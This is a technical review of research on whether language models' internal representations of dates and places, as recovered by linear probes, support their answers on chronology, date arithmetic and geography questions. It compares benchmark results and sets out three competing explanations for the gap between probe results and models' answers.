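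The ordering test counted an answer as right if it contained the right word. This method matched human judgement on all 50 answers checked by hand, but it counts refusals as mistakes. Gemma 2 scored 36.3%, well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers contained neither "True" nor "False". A model that always answers "True" scores about 50%, so Llama 3.1's results may reflect a habit of answering "True" rather than ignorance of the order.

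Some of the figures are probably wrong as well. Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 each have the same score at 1, 10 and 100 years, and Llama 3.1 has the same score at 1 and 10. These are the separations that begin with the digit 1, so the most likely cause is a program that read the wrong results file. The same pattern appears in another test, in which Wallat and colleagues changed the year in a question by 1, 5 or 10 years. All six models have practically the same score for 1 and 10. If Qwen's 81.1% belongs to the 100-year pairs, its scores rise smoothly from 48.4% through 57.5% and 74.4% to 81.1%, much like GPT-4's. GPT-4 and Command R+ have no repeated scores at any separation, and Llama 3.1's scores are still flat without the doubtful points.

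Two further results suggest that the models' knowledge of dates depended heavily on how the question was asked. The researchers first replaced a year such as "in 2019" with a phrase such as "5 years ago". All the models could correctly give the year five years earlier, yet they got wrong 28 to 50% of the questions they had answered correctly when the year was stated. Some of these errors may be ordinary inconsistency between two wordings. The researchers also reversed questions, asking when a person held a post instead of who held it in a given year. GPT-4 answered 31.4% of the original questions correctly, but only 16.5% correctly in both directions.

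*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found a similar effect of distance. Models ordered events better when the events were centuries apart, though they almost never got long lists entirely right.

### Before and after

Models had already struggled to order events in a task that didn't involve dates. In *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and asked whether one event in it happened before another, then asked the same question with "after" in place of "before". A model got credit only if it answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time.

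GPT-4 succeeded on 64.3% of the pairs and gave the same answer to both questions on 31.3%. Llama-2-70b gave the same answer on 92.4%, so it must have been answering "yes" or "no" almost regardless of the question. The same model's hidden states yielded famous people's year of death with an R² of 0.835. The two results are hard to compare, because the test concerned events within a passage and the base model had no training in answering questions. The chat version of Llama-2-70b gave contradictory answers on 58.0% of pairs, or 49.0% with a few worked examples in the prompt, so at least part of the base model's failure came from poor handling of the question.

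In a second test, models had to pick out the events in a short text and list them in chronological order. GPT-4 ordered 60.5% of event pairs correctly, compared with 77.1% for TemporalBART, a much smaller model trained for this purpose. The score also penalized models for failing to extract the events in the required form, which probably hurt the general-purpose models more.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that ordinary text is a poor source for learning chronology. Writers often tell events out of order, and the team found only a weak correlation between the order of sentences and the order of the events they describe. Gurnee and Tegmark had concluded that a model has a "world model" of time because a probe can recover years from it. Qiu and colleagues objected that the term implies an ability to simulate how things unfold. This disagreement is partly about terminology, but the Qiu team's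 test shows that a model can contain information about dates and still be very bad at telling whether one event came before or after another.

### Counting when the question states the dates

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,850 questions on calculating with dates and times. It excludes questions that need extensive outside knowledge, so a model mostly has to calculate. One of the simpler questions is when a driver can first renew a licence that expires on 18 May 2017, if renewal is allowed up to 117 days in advance. The answer is 21 January, because 18 May is the 138th day of 2017 and 117 days before that is the 21st.

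The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three leading models of the time.

| Task | Questions | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or subtracting | 350 | 58.6 | 76.3 | 71.1 |
| Comparing dates or times | 350 | 39.1 | 63.1 | 55.4 |
| Finding a duration | 200 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Scheduling | 250 | 29.6 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| Time zones | 100 | 74.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
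| Trick wording | 250 | 40.4 | 45.6 | 41.2 |
| Several operations | 350 | 26.6 | 46.9 | 62.6 |

Durations were by far the hardest. In one example, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model must work out how many days old Stella was when William was 400 days old. December 1999 has 15 days left after Stella's birth, and 3 October is the 277th day of the leap year 2000, so Stella is 292 days older and the answer is 692. A model that leaves out 29 February will answer 691.

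The most common mistake on durations was being off by exactly one day, and about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini's were within a day of the correct answer. Many other errors came from mishandling leap years or counting in the wrong direction. When asked how many months there are from February to October, for example, a model sometimes answered four, the number from October to February.

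The models could usually subtract whole years. Another part of *Test of Time* describes relations between invented entities and asks how many years one relation lasted. GPT-4 Turbo answered 80.0% of these questions correctly and Gemini 84.6%, even though they first had to find the right relation in a long list. Subtracting whole years is easier because it requires no knowledge of month lengths or leap days. The errors on comparison questions are harder to explain. These questions give both dates and ask, for example, whether 14 April 52 BC is earlier than 5 October 530 BC. GPT-4 scored only 63.1% in this category, so mixed date formats, or years that count backwards, were enough to cause errors on a task that requires no recall and very little arithmetic.

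Date arithmetic questions vary widely in difficulty. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) takes a question from an older test, "What is the time 10 year and 1 month after Feb, 1068", and makes it harder in stages. The original requires adding ten to the year and one to the month. The next stage adds days to both the starting date and the duration. The last stage gives the duration only in days, so that 10 years and 21 days from 26 February 1068 becomes 3,674 days, and the model has to know that the period includes three leap days. A high score on the original version is not evidence that a model can answer the last one.

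TRAM, a large collection of questions about time that Wang and Zhao published in 2024, includes 15,629 arithmetic questions, according to *Enhancing Temporal Understanding in LLMs for Semi-structured Tables* (2024). They range from shifting a month to converting between time zones. One asks in which week of 2007 the date 10-12-2007 falls. Under the usual international numbering, the answer is week 50 if the date means 10 December and week 41 if it means 12 October, so a model can count correctly and still choose the wrong option.

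### How tokenizers break up dates

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it, and it often splits a date written as a string of digits in places that don't match the day, month and year. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) compared how models split "10271606" (27 October 1606).

| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Clean division into month, day and year | 10 / 27 / 1606 |
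| OLMo | 10 / 27 / 16 / 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027 / 16 / 06 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 102 / 716 / 06 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 1 / 0 / 2 / 7 / 1 / 6 / 0 / 6 |

In GPT-4o's version, "716" joins the last digit of the day to the first two digits of the year. To put a number on such damage, the researchers defined a fragmentation ratio:

F = 0.10·s + 0.10·d + 0.05·(N − N₀) + 0.30·θ

Here s is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up the day, month or year, and d is 1 if it loses the separators between them. N is the number of pieces, N₀ is the number in the clean division, and θ ranges from 0 if the two sets of pieces are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. GPT-4o's split has three pieces, none of which match the clean ones, so F = 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40.

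The study then tested models on 6,500 questions with dates in many formats. Accuracy at working out what a date referred to tended to fall as fragmentation rose. The correlation between accuracy and fragmentation was −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six formats. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025, 61.7% on dates before 2000 and 58.2% on dates after 2025.

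This is weak evidence that fragmentation causes the errors. Old and future dates also appear less often in training text, which would lower accuracy regardless of the tokenizer. Nor do the date arithmetic scores follow fragmentation closely. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest average ratio (0.15) and the best score (64.7%), but Llama 3.1 8B, with a ratio of 0.29, scored 34.5%, while Qwen2.5 7B, with a ratio of 0.55, scored 40.6%. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate their measure rigorously. A later study, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), examines whether tokenization or the model's representation of time matters more.

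Models can also recombine the pieces of a fragmented date. Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats, half of them the same date written twice, and fitted a linear probe at each layer to identify the matching pairs. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe first reached 80% accuracy at layer 12 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and at layer 4 in the largest (7 billion). The same was true of dates after 2025. The researchers conclude that larger models recombine fragmented dates in earlier layers. Their results for 2010 to 2025 do not fit this conclusion, because the probe reached 80% only after more than half the layers in the three larger models and never reached it in the smallest.

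They also traced the order in which Llama 3 seemed to assemble the pieces of a date. The order mostly followed the pieces and the date's format rather than going from year to month to day, but they did not validate the tracing method for this use.

Models can reassemble a date correctly and still fail to calculate with it. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 95.7% of questions on whether two strings such as "20251403" and "March 14th 2025" mean the same day, but only 56.7% of the date arithmetic questions, so most of its difficulty with arithmetic must have come after it had read the date. One arithmetic question was to find the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. Both 18 November and 17 December 1997 counted as correct, since the starting date could be in April or May.

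### Date arithmetic in 2026

The best models can now count the days between dates almost perfectly when they write out their reasoning. Han and Liu (2026) tested this in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* with the traditional Chinese cycle of sixty day names, which repeats without a break. Finding a day's name means counting the days from a date whose name is known and taking the remainder after dividing by 60. For example, 1 October 1949 had the first name in the cycle. The date 22 September 2009 came 21,906 days later, which is 365 full cycles and 6 days, so it has the seventh name. The count can run to about 55,000 days, and an error of one day gives the wrong name.

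The table shows accuracy on 100 dates. For the last column, the prompt also gave the counting rules and the name of the reference day in 1949.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Written reasoning with rules and reference day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not tested | 96 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 71 | 97 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 86 | 89 |
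| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 4 | 61 | 95 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0 | 2 | 45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 2 | 29 |

The strongest models therefore count the days between two stated dates almost perfectly under these conditions. The Claude models did so with reasoning effort set to low. Adding or subtracting days from a date uses the same calendar rules, so models very probably do that almost perfectly too. This is a large change from 2024, when GPT-4 got 16% on durations, and from early 2025, when the best score on the time arithmetic task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) was 77.0%.

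Many of the remaining errors came from recall, although they would look like arithmetic errors to a reader who saw only the final answers. Haiku's score rose from 71% to 97% once it had the rules and the reference day, so it could already count well enough. Qwen3.6 usually started from a date it had given the wrong name. When it had more room to reason, 39% of its wrong answers matched a correct count from such a date, compared with 6% expected by chance.

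When the eleven open models that Han and Liu tested had to answer directly, however, none got more than 4% right, which is no better than always giving the most common name. Yet models with at least 4 billion parameters directly named the weekday of the same dates 34 to 84% of the time. Most of their errors were one day off. Han and Liu take this as a sign that the models had learned which weekdays go with which dates and were not counting. That is plausible, but a model that calculated the weekday internally and mishandled a leap year would also be off by one day.

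Knowledge also seems to matter more than calculation in the established benchmarks. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models separately on the arithmetic and non-arithmetic parts of *Test of Time* and TRAM. Scores rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the part used for training, but on the corresponding part of the other benchmark, scores changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points. The team also had GPT-4o rate each question for the abilities it requires, and found that performance depended more on knowledge than on quantitative or logical reasoning. They conclude that date arithmetic, as these benchmarks test it, is not a single skill that a model either has or lacks. However, TRAM is multiple-choice and *Test of Time* is not, which could explain some of the failure to transfer.

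Small, inexpensive models still perform unevenly. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% on TRAM's multiple-choice questions but 67.0% when it had to write a short answer. GPT-5 nano scored 89.4% and 43.6% on the same two formats. On *Test of Time*, the two models scored 66.9% and 32.0%, respectively, but correct answers in the wrong format counted as failures, which probably explains much of GPT-5 nano's low score. Other tests combine many steps, and models still have room for improvement on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 83.0% on the generated problems in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026), and GPT-5 scored below 60 on the date puzzles in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026).

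Clock changes and time zones add rules that plain date arithmetic lacks. When the clocks go forward in the United States, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m., and when they go back, some clock times occur twice. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* tests these cases, crossings of the international date line, and time zones that are not a whole number of hours apart. GPT-5 nano answered 73.2% of 500 realistically worded questions correctly, and the older open models with usable results answered 10 to 28% correctly.

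These scores probably understate what the models can do, because responses were limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little space for working. Bad formatting explains only some of the errors. On a larger, computer-generated set of questions, spelling out the required format for Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, raised the share of its answers in a valid form from 74.6% to 97.8%, but the share of correct answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. Training four open models on 60,011 computer-generated examples raised their scores on similar questions to between 74.6% and 86.6%. On the realistically worded questions, the trained models with usable results scored only 36.6% to 45.2%.

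## Three explanations of the gap

When a question states the dates, the model doesn't need to recall them, so errors on such questions have little to do with what probes recover. The puzzle is why models fail on questions that give only names. Probes recover the positions of American places from Llama-2-70b fairly well, yet the same model wrongly placed Reno east of San Diego every time. Perhaps the map exists only in the probe, which learned it from the researcher's coordinates. Perhaps the model has the positions but fails when it has to compare or calculate with them. Or perhaps it compares them properly, but the positions are too imprecise to answer the question.

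### The probe supplies the geometry

Networks can encode information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on ordinary sentence pairs and others on an equal number of pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgement. They then fitted probes to recover the tense of new sentences. For one typical design, the probe was right 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes for whether a sentence's subject was singular also did about equally well in both cases (79.5% and 78.8%).

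Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it still made no difference whether tense was useful in training. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes identified the strings that contained it with accuracy well above chance.

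These networks predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the probes were small neural networks rather than linear probes. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, by Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, reports a similar result in BERT, which is a transformer. Probes can recover whether the subject is singular or plural from the hidden state of any word in the sentence, but when the researchers changed those hidden states, they found that BERT chooses the verb form using only the subject and the words that agree with it.

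The parallel with geography is imperfect, because training rewards a language model for encoding roughly where a place is. Location helps the model predict mentions of a place's climate, language or currency. But a model could use location for these predictions without ever using it to compare two latitudes.

For maps, the objection can go further, since the coordinate itself may be missing from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this worry about their own probes. Suppose that a model holds no latitudes at all, only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The hidden state of any place in country c is then a vector v_c, and we can take these vectors to have length 1 and to lie at right angles to one another. A regression can choose the weights

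w = φ̄₁v₁ + φ̄₂v₂ + φ̄₃v₃ + …

where φ̄_c is the average latitude of the places in country c. The prediction for a place in country c is v_c · w = φ̄_c, because all the other products are zero. With two cities from each of three countries, this gives:

| City | True latitude | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tromsø, Norway | 69.7° | 64.8° |
| Oslo, Norway | 59.9° | 64.8° |
| Milan, Italy | 45.5° | 41.8° |
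| Palermo, Italy | 38.1° | 41.8° |
| Nairobi, Kenya | −1.3° | −2.7° |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4.0° | −2.7° |

The R² is 0.98. The probe correctly orders all 12 pairs of cities from different countries, but it cannot determine whether Milan or Palermo is further north, although their latitudes differ by about 800 km. The researcher supplied the latitudes in w. The model has no latitudes to subtract, so if it can correctly answer that Oslo is north of Nairobi, it must do so in some other way. On this account, the model fails to use a map because it has none.

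Real data come close to this toy example. Barenholtz calculated the score for predicting that every place in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset lies at its country's average position. The R² was 0.96, higher than the 0.911 of the best published linear probe. Predicting year of death from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00, to two decimals. Within single countries, the latitudes decoded from Llama-2-7b correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, and the longitudes at 0.23. Within single centuries, the correlation for year of death was 0.12. Barenholtz also replaced each decoded latitude with the average decoded latitude for the place's country. This discards all information about where in the country the place lies, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93.

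Associations between words can account for much of the decodable information. In the older, fixed word vectors that Barenholtz examined, names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west are closer to the names of American universities.

However, another of Barenholtz's results counts against the pure country-membership account. He removed from the hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe could not place anything on a world map, but it ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2-7b's hidden states therefore contain more local geography than the worldwide probe extracts, presumably because getting the countries right reduces a worldwide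 regression's error the most. For dates, the correlation within centuries barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13.

**Held-out block tests.** Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probes were only reading country membership. They fitted probes without any places from one country, then measured how well the probes located that country's places. They did the same with states, centuries and other groups. The toy probe would have no weight for the missing country, so it would put all of that country's places at the same uninformative spot. The table shows the average proximity error for Llama-2-70b, where an error of 0.5 is chance.

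| Dataset | Group left out | Error with the group included | Error with the group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | one country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | one state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | one borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | one century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | one decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | one year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

An error of 0.164 is much better than chance, so features for single countries cannot fully explain the result. But the error more than doubled, and the probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the middle of the data but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They conceded that membership features could still explain the results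 if they cross national borders. For example, a probe fitted without Denmark could place Danish towns quite well from a "Scandinavian" feature whose weight it had learned from Norway and Sweden.

The results for centuries are less impressive than they look. Someone who died in 1650 shares vocabulary with people who died in the 1590s and the 1710s, so a probe trained only on the neighbouring centuries can find the right date by interpolating. Barenholtz left out larger blocks. When everyone from one of five long periods was left out, R² for predicting year of death from Llama-2-7b fell from 0.78 to 0.19. When a whole continent was left out, R² fell below zero for both coordinates, and half of the predicted longitudes for the Americas were off by more than 150°. This test is harsh because a linear formula often has to extrapolate far beyond its data, and some of the failure may come from the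 conversion to degrees rather than from the model. None of these tests checks whether a probe can order two towns in the same country.

**How place information spreads over features.** In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) looked for geographic patterns without fitting a probe to coordinates. They recorded activations at three layers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, for 20,343 place names from the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states. For each neuron, they calculated Moran's I, a statistic that is high when neighbouring places have similar values. About 15% of the neurons (1,841) showed a clear pattern, but the patterns were rarely simple. One neuron had high values for the State of New York and Northern Ireland, and its values rose steadily from the north of Italy to the south.

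To separate such mixtures, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of features from a stock of 32,768. Only 67 features had a clear geographic pattern. One picked out Wales, another southern Italy, and another large cities on both sides of the Atlantic. A fourth combined north-east Italy with north-west England, for no obvious reason. De Sabbata and colleagues take the small number as a sign that the model spreads geographic information thinly. But 99.53% of the features never responded to any of the place names, so the 67 make up more than 40% of the roughly 150 that did.

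Features for Wales and southern Italy look like the membership features in the toy example, but at several scales. The prompts also included the name of the country, province or state, and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so some of the patterns may reflect only those words. Region features also do not prove that the probe, rather than the model, constructs the map. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model represents each place as a combination of nearby reference points, at several levels of detail. Enough overlapping regions do amount to a coordinate system, but the model may never add them up as the probe does.

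Karkada and colleagues give the best reason to think that some of the geometry is in the model. In several kinds of word vectors and in a language model's hidden states, they found, without supplying coordinates, that the strongest components for the American states vary slowly across the map. But their theory also explains how a model could acquire a map that it doesn't use. The months still formed a circle in word vectors after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to produce it. If geometry arises as a by-product of many ordinary words, its presence is not evidence that the model uses it for comparisons.

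### The model has the values, but the calculation fails

Suppose instead that the values are real and the model draws on them. To answer whether Dante died before Marco Polo, it still has to bring together two years from different tokens, compare them and turn the result into "yes" or "no".

A model that answers directly has a fixed number of layers in which to retrieve the values and compute with them. Llama-2-7b has 32, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores levelled off about halfway through. If the computation needs the values at full quality, about 16 layers remain for it. That may be enough for a subtraction, but the haversine formula requires sines, cosines, squares, a sum and an arctangent, in order, and the model cannot use the same layer twice in one pass. Written reasoning relaxes this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in a new pass through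 all the layers.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, traced the process in small networks trained from scratch on invented facts. One task was to chain two facts, as when "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" give the year Barack's wife was born. The eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but at that point solved at most 9.2% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as much training, it solved almost all of them. Even after two million steps, it could not combine facts that it had seen only on their own.

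Wang and colleagues found out why by swapping hidden states between runs. The network retrieved Michelle in its lower layers and then had to look up her birth year in its upper layers. The upper layers needed their own copy of that fact, but training had stored copies there only of facts it had used in the second step of a lookup.

The network succeeded at a different task, comparing two entities' values, even with facts it had seen only on their own. It could retrieve both values at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. This matters for places and dates because a question such as which of two cities is further north is a comparison, so Wang and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect models to answer it correctly. Most research on how language models combine facts concerns chains of facts, and its discouraging results apply only partly to comparisons.

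Those results suggest that a model can hold a value without using it. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers asked models chained questions and could decode the right answer from the hidden states at the question's last token in 71 to 86% of the cases that the models answered correctly, and in 33 to 65% of those they answered wrongly. The models identified the final entity only in the middle to upper layers, which leaves few layers for any further step. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), several studies have found that upper layers often fail to use an intermediate value that the model has retrieved correctly.

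A model may also store a value in a form it can't use for further reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) hypothesizes that training on single facts puts values in a form that works as an output but not as the input to another step. If this holds for geography, a model that has learned to write "41.9" after "the latitude of Rome is" may be unable to use that number in a subtraction. This would explain how models can name the years of two events and still order them badly, as several did in Wallat and colleagues' tests.

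*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the strict layer-by-layer account. It reports that, at the last token, later entities in a chain are often easier to decode than earlier ones, even in shallow layers. Models may therefore reach some answers by association, without first completing each step.

How much the calculation limits a model seems to depend heavily on the model. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained transformers with up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three birth years and statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". All the facts were in the prompt, so the models did not need to recall any from training. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 unrelated tokens surrounded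 the statements.

Larger models do far better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models to add two recalled numbers without writing out their reasoning, for example uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of similar questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0%. Adding two recalled numbers is about as hard as subtracting one recalled year from another, so a strong model that knows the years of two events should be able to order them without writing out its reasoning.

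Scores fell as questions required more steps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on two-step questions and 34% on three-step questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The older GPT-4 scored only 9.7% on two-step questions. Greenblatt warns of a small chance that Gemini sometimes did reasoning that wasn't visible, which would inflate its scores.

Gemini's scores also depended on filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini's two-step score was 46%. Filler gives a model more tokens to work with but does not add layers, so a shortage of layers cannot be the only thing that limits models.

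### The values are too coarse or on the wrong scale

The third possibility is that the model brings the two cities' positions together and compares them correctly, but the positions are rough. It would then do well on cities that are far apart, such as Oslo and Nairobi, and badly on closer ones, such as Reno and San Diego. GPT-4's results on ordering events fit this explanation, because its accuracy rose steadily with the time between the events.

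The values are likely to be rough. Knowing that Bamako is in West Africa helps a great deal in predicting the next word of a text about it, but knowing its latitude to a tenth of a degree hardly ever does. Precision also takes many components. Karkada and colleagues predicted this and then confirmed it with historical years in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, where the probe's error shrank as they added components. The weak correlations that Barenholtz found within countries and centuries also suggest that the values are rough.

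A model can also encode a value precisely but on a scale that is hard to convert to degrees or years. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to only the strongest few components of the hidden states. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R², so the probes' predictions were in roughly the right order well before they were accurate in degrees or years. They concluded that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe needs many extra weights to convert it. A model that compared positions in such a system could order cities well and still misjudge the distances between them.

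Karkada and colleagues' mathematics shows how this could happen. Let a timeline run from x = −1 to x = 1, and let the association between two years decay as exp(−Δx/σ), where Δx is the gap between them. The strongest component then varies as sin(kx), where k satisfies

k = π − arctan(σk)

For σ = 1, k is about 2.03. The sine peaks at x = π/(2k), or about 0.77, and then declines. A model that relied on this component alone would underestimate intervals towards the ends of the timeline and reverse the order of the latest dates. The weaker components correct the distortion if the model uses them. The wraparound at 180° further distorts longitude.

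The main difficulty for this explanation is that models can often state values much more precisely than probes decode them. Llama 3.1 gave the exact year for more than half the events in Wallat and colleagues' test. If it used those years to order events, it would not need a rough position on a timeline, and coarse values could hardly explain why it stayed at 50% for events a century apart. Defenders have to add that a model uses the exact value only when asked for it, and a rough one when comparing values. That is possible, but it makes the explanation similar to the idea that the exact value exists in a form unsuitable for calculation.

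### Comparisons that do not match

Part of the gap may come from comparing results that involve different models, places and measures. The best-known probing results come from Llama-2, while many of the poor answers come from other models. Gurnee and Tegmark excluded obscure places from their world dataset, while GPSBench and MultiGlobeQA include many. Even for Llama-2-70b, which researchers have both probed and tested with questions, the probe scores cover thousands of American places and the direction test had 14 questions, half of them chosen to mislead. R² also gives credit for near misses, whereas a direction answer is marked right or wrong, so an R² of 0.86 is consistent with many wrong answers on close pairs.

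Greenblatt's results suggest how much such differences can matter. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% on two-step questions, but 52% on a selection about better-known facts. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53% with the same change of questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to add two recalled numbers without worked examples, it scored 64.7% if the question appeared once in the prompt and 84.7% if it appeared five times. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so a 20-point gap between a probe and an answer could disappear with a change of prompt. A fair test would use the same model, the same names and prompts as similar as possible for both measurements.

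Mismatches probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of the models that Wallat and colleagues tested ordered events less accurately than their dating scores would suggest, although those tests didn't use a probe.

### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of evidence can help distinguish the explanations. The first is the probe-and-compute baseline, the score from applying the correct formula to the probe's decoded values. The second is an intervention, in which researchers change the decoded value inside the model and see whether its answer changes. The third is whether models with more decodable values give better answers, and the fourth is whether written reasoning closes the gap.

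| Test | The probe supplies the geometry | The calculation fails | The values are too coarse or on the wrong scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-and-compute baseline | Can beat the model, because the probe has coordinates that the model lacks; poor within a country | Clearly beats the model's direct answers | No better than the model if the values are coarse, with errors on the same close pairs; may beat it on distances if only the scale is wrong |
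| Changing the decoded value | Answers hardly change, or change no more than after a random change of the same size | Answers to recall questions change as expected; relational answers change weakly or erratically | Relational answers change in the expected direction |
| Comparing models | No link between decodability and good answers once one allows for the models' general ability | A weak link, because better values do not repair the calculation | A strong link, especially for close pairs |
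| Written reasoning | Helps if the model can state the values in words, however well or badly the probe does | Helps a great deal | Helps little, unless writing brings out sharper values |

No single row is enough to decide between the explanations. A baseline could beat the model either because the calculation fails or because the probe supplied the map, and it takes an intervention to distinguish the two. If the intervention has no effect, though, the researchers may have changed the wrong layer or token. When a model succeeds with written reasoning, the cause may be better calculation or more precise recall.

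If the probe supplies the geometry for one quantity in one model, the other two explanations are ruled out for that quantity, because a model that doesn't represent latitude can't miscalculate with it or represent it too coarsely. But this explanation may be true of some quantities and not others. For example, a model could represent the positions of countries but have only membership features for the towns within them.

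A model can easily have both coarse values and an unreliable calculation, and each problem makes the other harder to detect. A small error in latitude may not affect a comparison that the model does well, but it can change the result when the comparison is unreliable. How much each problem contributes probably also varies between models. The 8-billion-parameter transformers that Allen-Zhu trained struggled to combine two facts given in their context, so precise values would have helped little. Gemini 3 Pro can add two recalled numbers correctly nine times out of ten, so if such a model gets the direction between two neighbouring towns wrong, imprecise positions are the more likely cause.

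## How good would answers computed from the decoded values be?

The probe-and-compute baseline is the score obtained by applying the correct formula to values decoded from the model's hidden states. If the model compares two positions correctly and errs only because they are rough, this baseline should be no higher than the model's own score. To compute it, a researcher gives the model each question, saves the hidden states at the two names, and decodes a value from each with a probe fitted on other names. The researcher then enters the two values into the formula, which is subtraction for questions about order in time or north and south, and the haversine formula for distance. The results are graded the same way as the model's own answers.

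Both scores must use the same model, names and prompt. The prompt is the easiest to overlook. A hidden state reflects all the text before it, so in "Did Dante die before Marco Polo?" the hidden states for "Marco Polo" are also affected by "Dante" and the rest of the earlier text. The probe should therefore use hidden states from that question rather than from the names alone.

No one appears to have published this baseline for places or dates, but one can estimate it from published R² values with a few assumptions.

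### From R² to a share of correct orders

Let S be the spread (the standard deviation) of the true values. It follows from the definition of R² that the probe's typical error is

σ = S√(1 − R²)

Now take two items whose true values, x and x + Δ, are Δ apart. The probe returns x + e₁ and x + Δ + e₂, and the decoded difference is Δ + (e₂ − e₁). If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, their difference has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², or a standard deviation of σ√2. The order comes out right whenever the decoded difference is positive, and the chance of that is

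P(correct order) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

Φ(x) is the normal cumulative distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

The table applies this to two of the datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark probed in Llama-2-70b. The assumed spreads are 400 years for the death dates of historical figures and 18 years for the release dates of songs, films and books. For historical figures, R² is 0.835, so the typical error is 400 × √0.165, or about 162 years. For songs, films and books, R² is 0.885, so the typical error is 18 × √0.115, or about 6 years.

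| True separation | Historical figures, correct order | Entertainment, correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 55% |
| 5 years | 51% | 72% |
| 10 years | 52% | 88% |
| 20 years | 53% | 99% |
| 100 years | 67% | – |
| 300 years | 90% | – |
| 500 years | 99% | – |

So a calculator working from the decoded death years would do little better than chance at telling whether Dante or Marco Polo died first, since they died three years apart. It would still get a third of pairs wrong when the deaths were a century apart. The two R² values differ by only 0.05, but one of the corresponding errors is about 27 times the other. *How High Is 0.6?* points out that the same R² can mean different things in different datasets. In one of its simulations, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data held less information, though the model recovered about the same share of it.

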